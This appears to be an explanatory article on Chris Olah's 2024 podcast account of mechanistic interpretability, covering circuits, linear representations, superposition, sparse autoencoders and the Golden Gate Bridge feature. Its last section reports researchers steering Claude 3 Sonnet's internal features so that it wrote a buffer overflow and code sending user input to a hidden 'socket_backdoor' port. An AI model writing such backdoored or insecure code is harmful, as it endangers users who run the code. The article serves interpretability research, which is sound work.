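# Chris Olah on mechanistic interpretability: the Lex Fridman Podcast interview of November 2024

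## The interview and its first example: a car detector in an image model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out which algorithms it runs. Neural networks are the programs behind most current AI, from image classifiers to chatbots. Developers create them with an automatic training procedure instead of writing them line by line, so they mostly cannot explain how a given network arrives at its output.

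Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was among the people who began using the name. On 11 November 2024 he explained the field to a general audience in episode 452 of Lex Fridman's podcast. His segment runs from 4:17:45 to 5:14:26, after those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Amanda Askell, who works on the character of its Claude models. Olah co-wrote much of the work he describes.

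### Neurons, weights and activations

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each one by a number (a weight) and adds up the results. In the image model Olah discusses, a negative total then becomes zero and a positive total passes through unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, and people say the neuron "fires" when its activation is high. The first layer receives the pixels of a picture, and the last gives a score to each possible label.

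Training sets the weights through gradient descent, a procedure that changes them in small steps, each slightly reducing the network's error on example data. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each picture.

In the first of Olah's two comparisons, people grow a neural network as they might grow a plant. The designers choose the architecture, which is the scaffold, and the training objective, which is the light the plant grows towards. Olah calls the result "almost biological" and says its makers have to study it as a biologist would.

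The other comparison is with compiled software, machine instructions that a computer can run but a person can hardly read. The weights correspond to the instructions and the activations to the program's memory. Someone who reverse-engineers an instruction such as "add the contents of A to B" learns little without knowing what A and B hold. Similarly, a weight between two neurons can't be interpreted without knowing what both neurons respond to. Olah had used an earlier form of the idea in his 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, where he listed lines of code such as "is_wheel = ???" and "is_car = ???" and proposed filling in the neurons first, then the weights between them.

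This aim differs from that of saliency maps, an older technique that highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most for the network's answer. A map might highlight a dog's snout. Olah says that may be useful to know, but he wants to understand what the network computes from the snout, which the map doesn't show.

He also thinks researchers should work from the bottom up, and his slogan for this is "gradient descent is smarter than you". People train networks because they don't know how to write such programs themselves, so they should not expect to guess what is inside. One example is the high-low-frequency detector, a neuron that fires when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that they had not anticipated this detector, but that it seemed natural once they understood it, because a sharp object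 in front of a blurred background produces this pattern along its edge.

### A recipe for a car

*Zoom In* is an essay about InceptionV1, an image classifier that was state of the art in 2015. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, and Olah spent roughly five years, on and off, looking at them. Many had no obvious meaning, but others responded cleanly to curves, car wheels, floppy ears, or dogs with long snouts facing left.

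One neuron, in a layer called mixed4c, responds to cars. Olah found how the network builds it by looking at the weights. The car neuron has strong connections to neurons in the previous layer that detect windows, wheels and car bodies. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture. Each connection therefore has a spatial layout. For the car neuron, the window weights are high at the top of the grid and the wheel weights are high at the bottom. The car-body weights are positive more or less everywhere, especially in the lower part.

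Suppose, using invented numbers, that a window counts +2 in the upper half of the grid and −1 in the lower half, a wheel counts −1 above and +2 below, and a car body counts +0.5 above and +1 below. An upright car has a window above, and a wheel and a body below, which gives 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5, which is set to zero, so the neuron does not fire. Olah calls the real version a "very simple, crude recipe", but it is an algorithm that he read directly from the weights.

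Olah calls this a circuit, which he and his colleagues define as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. They stress that a claim about a circuit can turn out false, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

The car detector is a good teaching example, but there is more evidence for the curve detectors in an earlier layer. *Zoom In* gives the car detector a few paragraphs and offers seven separate arguments for the curve detectors. The team showed these neurons synthetic curves, and rotated real images until one detector stopped firing and the next one began. They also set the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the algorithm, and got detectors that largely behaved like the originals. They still could not explain the role of many smaller weights.

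Olah speaks of "features" rather than neurons because a concept doesn't always have its own neuron. One layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car information over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. Each carries a little of it, and none represents cars on its own. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons. The layer still represents the concept as a particular combination of activations, which is called a feature. Olah describes features as idealized neurons, "the things that we would have liked the neurons to be". A feature may correspond to one neuron, as in mixed4c, or to a weighted mixture of many.

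### Directions with meanings

All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which Olah calls the core hypothesis of the approach. The activations of a layer with 500 neurons are a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a 500-dimensional space. A weighted mixture of neurons is a direction in that space. According to the hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions, and more activation along a direction means more of the concept. For example, stronger activation of the car feature indicates higher confidence that there is a car.

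Olah asks the listener to imagine a neuron that means one thing when its activation is between one and two, and something entirely different when it is between three and four. He thinks this would be inefficient. A single later neuron applies one weight and one cutoff to this input, so its response can only rise or only fall as the input increases. It cannot respond only to values between one and two. Picking out that range would take several extra neurons.

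His main illustration comes from word embeddings, which turn every word into a list of numbers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that one can do arithmetic with these lists: king − man + woman ≈ queen. Take made-up vectors with two coordinates, the first for royalty and the second for gender:

- king = (0.9, 0.7)
- man = (0.1, 0.8)
- woman = (0.1, −0.8)
- queen = (0.8, −0.9)

Subtracting man from king gives (0.8, −0.1), and adding woman gives (0.9, −0.9), which is very close to queen. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and the gender direction doesn't line up with any single one, but the arithmetic is the same. Olah's other example is sushi − Japan + Italy, which gives a vector near pizza. His main point is that adding vectors can change gender without changing royalty, or change the country and still give a food.

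The arithmetic is less dependable than the famous examples suggest. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, reportedly solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger, more varied one. One can also easily confuse Olah's property with a weaker one, that a simple linear classifier can separate pictures with a car from pictures without one. Such classifiers work well for many modern models, but as *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out, this does not guarantee one consistent direction that turns "no car" into "car" wherever one adds it.

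### What counts against it

Lex Fridman asked whether the hypothesis holds, and Olah said that everything he had seen in naturally trained networks was consistent with it. He mentioned two possible exceptions. Some recent work described multidimensional features, "more like a manifold of directions" (a manifold is a smooth shape, such as a curve or a surface), but he still counted these as linear. Other papers suggested that very small models might use non-linear representations, and he thought "the jury's still out" on that. He didn't name the papers, but two from 2024 fit the description.

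Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. A circle takes two coordinates, but their definition counts a feature as truly two-dimensional only if it can't be split into two independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would fail because each can vary without the other. They then tested whether models use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers moved the activation to a different day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also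 has the circle but got only 8 of 49 right, so finding such a shape does not show that a model can calculate with it.

The disagreement with Olah here is partly about the word "linear". Engels and colleagues agree that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane. It is non-linear only in the sense that one line is not enough.

Later work has complicated the picture of a circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether the stretch of the circle between Monday and Tuesday means anything. They drew a smooth closed curve through the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved an early-layer activation around it at constant speed. The model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly in between. Engels and colleagues had seen phrases like "very late on Monday" push the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues saw this too,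 but for clock times the push was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. An irrelevant phrase like "very rainy" had a similar effect. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along a separate late–early direction changed it by one to two hours.

These results seem to bring the weekdays closer to Olah's picture than the circle did. Time of day has its own direction, almost at right angles to the weekday plane. When a prompt is ambiguous between two days, the activation mostly stays on one day's spoke and moves inwards, so less activation means less confidence, as with the car detector. But the seven spokes lie in one plane, so they are not seven independent directions. Weekdays are also discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour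 to future work. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists 2025 studies that report spirals for numbers in addition and for the periodic table.

The small-model exception is more serious. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. The largest networks, with 512 or 1,024 dimensions of memory, gave each position in the sequence its own set of directions. The smallest, with 48 or 64, used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and recorded its position by how strongly it was stored. Roughly, the first symbol is stored at full strength, the second much more weakly, and the third more weakly still. The network repeats the sequence by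 reading off the strongest symbol, subtracting it, and moving on to the next, so the team called these "onion representations".

This is nearly Olah's hypothetical neuron, whose meaning depends on how strongly it fires. In the 64-dimensional network, edits worked 87% of the time when they assumed the onion and 0% of the time when they assumed separate directions for each position. But this was a toy task in a type of network that few people now use for language, and an onion only suits material read back in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models are under similar pressure to compress, but they did not test any.

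Whether the hypothesis is true depends on how much it covers. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for the transformer models behind today's chatbots, while accepting that directions approximate many features well. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues would therefore test the claim case by case, specifying the model, layer, feature and dataset. Olah moves between the two versions in the interview. He first says roughly that "everything" is directions with meanings. A few minutes later he says that linear representation is at least "very,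 very widespread", a claim that has held up much better.

Some apparent failures come from guessing the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. When researchers used a linear classifier to predict whether each square held a black or a white piece, it was only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when they instead used one to predict whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The representation was linear, but in terms the researchers had not thought of, which is a good argument for Olah's bottom-up approach.

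### Working under a theory that may be wrong

Olah anticipates the objection that he is relying heavily on an unproven claim. He answers that there is "a virtue in taking hypotheses seriously" and pushing them as far as they will go. His example comes from his colleague Tom Henighan, a former physicist. People once believed that heat was a fluid, called caloric, that flowed from hot things into cold ones. The theory was wrong, but it was hard to disprove and useful to work with, and Olah says the developers of the first combustion engines believed in it.

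One difficulty with this defence is that the tools may hide the failures. Lee and colleagues count dozens of papers that assume linearity to justify a linear method, and such a method will tend to find linear structure whether or not something else would describe the network better. Csordás and colleagues make the same complaint about the field as a whole. Their own paper, however, supports Olah's view fairly well. They began with the linear hypothesis, tried a second version when the first failed, and looked for something else only because the smallest networks plainly solved the task and neither version could explain how. Being wrong about linearity would still be a serious setback. In a 2024 note that Csordás and colleagues quote, Olah himself wrote that without linearity "it's back to the drawing board", and that even the meaning of weights would be an open question again.

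### The same features elsewhere

Olah believes that the same features and circuits form again and again in different networks, a claim known as universality. If they didn't, his five years studying InceptionV1 would have taught him little about other networks. In 2020, Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low-frequency detectors in several image models with different architectures, and in models trained on photographs of places instead of the usual objects. They called this evidence "anecdotal". The team had not yet compared whole circuits across models, and two features in different networks may fire on the same pictures but detect different things, such as fur and dogs.

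Olah extends the claim to brains, noting that monkeys have curve detectors too. Neuroscientists have also found human neurons that respond to one famous person, such as the actress Halle Berry, and Olah saw something similar when he studied image models at OpenAI. Every network he and his colleagues looked at had a neuron for Donald Trump, which fired for pictures of his face and for the word "Trump". Only some of the networks had a neuron for Barack Obama or Hillary Clinton. This suggests that a network's neurons depend on what was prominent in its training data, as well as on any natural way of dividing up the world.

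The best evidence comes from high-low-frequency detectors, because researchers found them in artificial networks before finding them in animals. *Zoom In* had said that discovering a feature in artificial networks and later in biology would be extremely strong evidence for universality, and had named these detectors as a candidate. Olah told Lex Fridman that follow-up work had since found them "in rats or mice". He probably meant a 2023 preprint by Ding, Tran and colleagues, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*. *Nature Neuroscience* published the final version, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, in February 2026.

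The team showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the visual cortex, and trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response. They then used the network to design 20 images for each neuron that differed as much as possible but should all excite it strongly. The next day they showed these images to the same mice. The neurons responded at about 75% of the level that their single best image produced, close to the predicted 85%. For many neurons, the patch of the visual field they respond to had two parts. One part had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a certain texture. About three quarters of the neurons preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part.

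This closely resembles what Olah's team saw in InceptionV1 and seems to serve the same purpose, finding the edges of objects. The match is not exact, because *Zoom In* mentions no texture side that tolerates shifts, and the mouse neurons tend to prefer fine detail on one side, with some exceptions. The most direct test of edges, in which 99% of the neurons preferred pictures containing a boundary, used the artificial stand-in rather than the animals.

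Olah offers what he calls "wild speculation" about why brains and image models should agree, and adds that he knows nothing about neuroscience. He guesses that some concepts are natural categories. A room is full of lines, and the simplest way to describe it uses the idea of a line. On this view, a system that learns simple descriptions of what it sees will arrive at that idea, whether it is a brain or an image model. The mouse result fits this guess, but it concerns an early stage of vision, and *Zoom In* had already left open whether such low-level features are typical.

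## A one-layer language model: superposition and sparse autoencoders

Olah could read the car circuit because each neuron in it had one main meaning. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), which Olah co-wrote, describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages from a browser to a website) and Korean text. Even neurons with one main meaning may have a second role. Olah told Lex Fridman that when a curve detector fires at 5% of its maximum, the picture tends to show something other than a curve, and that this weak firing could be noise or could mean something.

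Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to read. If two neurons have three meanings each, the weight between them could stand for nine interactions. Olah also gives what he calls a deeper reason for wanting units with one meaning, which is that the number of states a layer can be in grows exponentially with its size. Even if 500 neurons could only be on or off, they would have more than 10¹⁵⁰ combinations, too many to check one at a time. If the layer consists of parts that each mean one thing whatever the others are doing, a researcher can study the parts separately.

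### More concepts than dimensions

Word embeddings have a similar problem. If every concept needs a direction at right angles to all the others, an embedding with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 concepts. The arithmetic with sushi, Japan and Italy works, yet Olah doubts that Italy would be one of the 500, because singular and plural, noun and verb, and many other things would come first.

The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions. They can do this if the features' directions are only nearly at right angles to each other and few features are present at once. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because when there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to help represent several features.

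A small example shows why few features can be active at once. Three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, each represent one feature. The dot product of two such arrows, which measures how far they point the same way, is −0.5 for every pair. If only the first feature is active, the activation is the first arrow, and its dot products with the three arrows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative numbers to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct, so two dimensions have stored three features. If the first two features are active together, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and both features appear at half their true strength. If all three are active, the arrows cancel out and every dot product is zero.

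How much this matters depends on how rare the features are. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 1% of the cases where any is present. If each is present half the time, that rises to 57%, and the scheme is useless. Most concepts are rare, and as Olah says, a text usually isn't about Japan and Italy at the same time.

The general version of this comes from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics. Squeezing a long list of numbers into a shorter one normally destroys information, but if the long list is sparse, meaning mostly zeros, one can often recover it with very high probability.

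The number of almost perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. By a standard bound, 500 dimensions have room for about 77,000 directions that are all within 18° of perpendicular to each other, and 1,000 dimensions have room for almost six billion. The small overlaps still add up when many features are active, so sparsity remains necessary. Olah thinks the space probably isn't what limits the number of features. The number of weights sets another upper bound, because a network needs weights to connect its features.

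In the strongest version of the hypothesis, the computation is in superposition too. Olah describes an "upstairs model", a much larger network in which every neuron has one meaning and only a few connections. The network researchers observe is a shadow of this larger one. On this view, gradient descent in effect searches through very sparse networks and compresses the best one into a small, dense network that runs fast on graphics chips.

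### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer really is a sparse mixture of features, one can try to recover them. The standard technique is dictionary learning. Given many activation vectors, it looks for a set of directions, the dictionary, such that each vector is roughly a sum of a few of them. Anthropic's team used a simple form of this called a sparse autoencoder, a separate network with two layers. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the follow-up paper on the much larger model Claude 3 Sonnet, give these formulas for an activation vector x:

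- Encoder: fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)
- Decoder: x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖, averaged over many x

For each feature i, the encoder takes the dot product of x with a list of weights wᵢ and adds a constant bᵢ. ReLU then sets negative results to zero, which gives the feature's activation. The readings in the 120° example worked the same way, except that here training sets the weights and constants, and a negative bᵢ can also remove small positive overlaps. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activation, then adds the results and a fixed vector c to produce x̂, an approximate reconstruction of x.

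The first term of the loss is the squared error of this reconstruction, and it pushes the features to carry the information in x. The second term penalises activity, with a strength set by λ. Suppose x has length 1 and points along a single feature of length 1. Rebuilding it from that feature incurs a penalty of λ. Rebuilding it from two features that lie 45° to either side takes an activation of 0.71 from each, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours dictionaries whose directions match recurring patterns. It multiplies each activation by the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise halve every activation and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing x̂.

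Neither term refers to any concept. Olah says his team lets the autoencoder find whatever features are there, rather than assuming there is one for, say, the programming language PHP and looking for it. People, or another AI model, then have to work out what each feature means.

Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak method, a sparse autoencoder, whose first layer is about as powerful as a layer of the model. Exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case, and a language model doesn't either. A more powerful algorithm might therefore extract features that the model itself can't access.

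### Arabic, Hebrew and Base64

The model in *Towards Monosemanticity* is roughly the simplest language model that has this problem. Its single layer has an attention block, which moves information between words, and a block of 512 neurons. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations. The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096.

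To test a feature, the team needed a way to recognize its concept without relying on the feature. Arabic and Hebrew script have their own ranges of characters, and Base64, a way of writing binary data as text, uses only letters, digits, "+" and "/". The team used these character sets to estimate how much more likely a piece of text was in the given script or code than in the data as a whole, and compared this score with the feature's activation.

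Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when it is strongly active. The team also looked for matching features in a second model trained on the same data from a different random start.

| Feature | Correlation with the score | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
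|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The low figure for Base64 seems to arise mostly because the score is also high for hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. None of the three features matches a single neuron. The neuron closest to the Arabic feature fires for a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a tiny part.

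The team also tested the features by changing their values. When they set the Arabic feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held a feature at a high value while the model generated text, its output matched the feature's supposed meaning. These tests are strong evidence for the interpretations because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, not their effect on the output, so its training doesn't force a feature's effect to match its supposed meaning.

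Across the whole dictionary, the median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the second model, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so the features are not an accident of one training run. But the second model is weaker evidence because it had the same design and training data as the first, so the match could be largely due to the text.

The team had picked these features because they were easy to check. To judge typical features, one author scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. A score above 8 meant roughly that the meaning was clear. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so the author could not form a hypothesis about what a typical neuron meant. The dictionary is incomplete, however. When the team replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's version, the model kept 79% of the benefit it gets from that block.

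The number of features is also unclear. The smallest dictionary has one Base64 feature, while the dictionary of 4,096 has three. One fires more on letters and another fires more on digits. The third, which puzzled the team at first, fires on Base64 strings that encode ordinary text. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suspect that an ideal set of features exists and that small dictionaries summarize it, but they take no position on whether the model is really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

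Olah credits Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues with getting very similar results to Anthropic's at around the same time. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, came out in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's. Lee Sharkey, one of the co-authors, had also co-written an interim report on the approach in December 2022.

For a while, Olah expected his research to end with an explanation of why superposition made the whole problem intractable. Instead, "a very natural simple technique just works". He still thinks the research might fail, but believes a significant part of the risk is behind him.

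### Autoencoders on random networks

Olah calls the success of sparse autoencoders "non-trivial validation" of linear representations and superposition, because such clean features were not guaranteed to appear. As a check, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, erasing what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of the features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the team could not make sense of them. They concluded that training had created a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

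In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the check on the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They randomized the weights in several ways and trained autoencoders on the resulting models. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the team measured how well each description picked out the tokens that activated its feature. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest, which fits the 2023 result.

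In a further control, the team kept the trained weights but replaced each word's embedding with fresh random noise, and the scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the clean features come from structure in the input. A random network still receives the same input each time a word occurs, and it may preserve much of the sparse structure already present in language, which would be enough to produce features for particular words. The standard scores don't capture one difference between trained and random models. In trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, while in random ones they mostly stay tied to one or a few.

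The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title identifies the metrics as the problem, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in randomly initialized ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, took the criticism further by showing that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features. They built artificial data with superposition, using 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs they tried accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of the designs found only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the best found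 43%.

They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping each feature's direction close to a random starting point. These did almost as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). This is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems, because the directions could still move until their cosine similarity with the starting point was 0.8. Such a direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any feature it needs to capture, while a random direction in a layer of that size would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the team froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6. In one design, the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders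 as such.

Clean-looking features are therefore weaker validation than Olah suggests, since some also appear in untrained networks. The interventions are better evidence. A random network makes no sensible predictions, so the Arabic feature's effect on Arabic text must come from training. This supports the idea that the model represents Arabic script as a direction. It is weaker evidence for superposition, because a few well-tested features do not show that the whole dictionary matches the features the network uses.

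### Networks that are sparse from the start

Another approach is to avoid superposition by building networks that are sparse in the first place. Olah told Fridman that this seems very principled, but his impression was that it "hasn't really panned out that well". He suggested that gradient descent may already find a good sparse network, the upstairs model, and fold it up efficiently, in which case a designer who imposes sparsity by hand will do worse.

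Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had also trained models in which very few neurons could be active at once, in the extreme case only one. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy model that has one neuron, which can only be on or off, and four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in a quarter of cases and ⅓ in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for two features, the probability is always ½, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training minimizes the loss, so it produces the neuron that fires for two features, which means that polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition.

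A year after the interview, a team at OpenAI got better results by limiting the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team then removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance on that task. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

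One of these tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit still works when the team removes the rest of the model, and the model does badly on the task without the circuit.

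Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Olah and colleagues had asked for this kind of prediction in 2020.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same capability, in training and in use. Making a model of fixed size sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team hasn't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The team doubts that sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. On harder tasks, concepts still spread over several neurons that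 also do other things.

In these results, sparse networks are still a poor way to build capable models, as Olah would expect if gradient descent already exploits sparsity. But they are useful for research, so his verdict on that point now looks too pessimistic.

It is less clear how much of a sparse model people can understand. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short rule for when each sampled weight matters, then tested the rules on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% of the non-zero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in another, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity clearly helps, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no such explanation.

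Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced OpenAI's main results but found evidence that the small circuits do not reflect what the full model computes. Olah raises a similar worry about his own field's tools in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025). Different algorithms can sort the same list, and a sparse replacement for part of a network could likewise give the right output by a different method than the original.

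## Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge feature

A one-layer model is far simpler than any chatbot. Olah told Lex Fridman that its clean features could have been a quirk of such models, and that larger ones might have needed a different explanation. Cunningham and colleagues had already found some evidence against this. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested it on a larger model by training sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models.

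The team worked on Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream, the running total that a transformer keeps for each token. The total starts as the token's embedding. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result, so halfway through the model the total is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. The team chose the middle layer because it expected to find abstract concepts there. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than a layer of neurons, so training takes less compute. If a model builds a feature over several layers, the parts are added together in the residual stream.

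The computing power needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, so for a fixed amount of computing power, more features means fewer steps. Olah's colleague Tom Henighan had worked on the original scaling laws, which predict how language models improve with size and data, and wanted to know whether autoencoders follow similar laws. They do, at least over the range the team tested. With the best split between features and steps, the loss fell roughly as a power law in computing power. The team used this result to decide how long to train its largest autoencoder.

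| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features (approx.) | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

A feature counts as dead if it never fires in a sample of 10 million tokens. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. As in the one-layer model, larger dictionaries split broad features into narrower ones, which is why the largest dictionary has eleven features for San Francisco.

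### The bridge feature

One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test this, the team took about 1,000 of the feature's activations and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well the text at each matched the description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strong activations all matched well. Some weaker ones occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

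This shows that the bridge is present when the feature fires strongly, but not that the feature fires whenever the bridge comes up. Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to measure the latter. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

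The team then tested what the feature does, using feature steering. They split the activation x into the autoencoder's reconstruction and an error term, set feature i in the reconstruction to a chosen value α, and added the unchanged error back. Everything else cancels out, so the new activation is

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Steering therefore moves the activation only along the feature's direction dᵢ. The team did this at every token and let the later layers run as usual. When they set α to 10 times the highest value seen in the training data, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

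Such extreme values, which put the model into states it would not reach by itself, were typically necessary to get interesting results. The team suspects they were needed because related features normally fire together, while steering changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

In the same week, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version called Golden Gate Claude. Dario Amodei described it in the episode, almost four hours before Olah's segment. He called it "kind of half a joke" and remembered it being available for a couple of days, but Anthropic says it was available for 24 hours. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had neither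 told the model to play a part nor trained it on new data.

Like the tests on the Arabic feature, the demo is good evidence that the direction causally affects the model's behaviour. The feature would normally have been inactive in most of these conversations, and switching it on changed the replies in the way expected from the team's interpretation.

### Insecure code and hidden cameras

Olah's own examples in the interview were two features for computer code, one for security vulnerabilities and one for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program. When the team held the first at five times its maximum, Claude wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, so copying the text overran the reserved memory, a common security flaw called a buffer overflow. Without steering, Claude reserved the right amount. When the team held the backdoor feature high, Claude wrote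 code that opened a port and sent the user's input to it, with variable names such as "socket_backdoor".

Both features also respond to images. The vulnerability feature fires for pictures of people clicking past a browser's warning about a website's security certificate. When the team looked for images that activate the backdoor feature, they found pictures of devices with hidden cameras, which Olah calls "the physical version of a backdoor". This delighted him because it shows how abstract the concept is.

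Lex Fridman noted that the published examples of insecure code were rather obvious. Olah replied that they are extreme because they were chosen for activating the feature most strongly. The feature also fires for subtler flaws such as buffer overflows.

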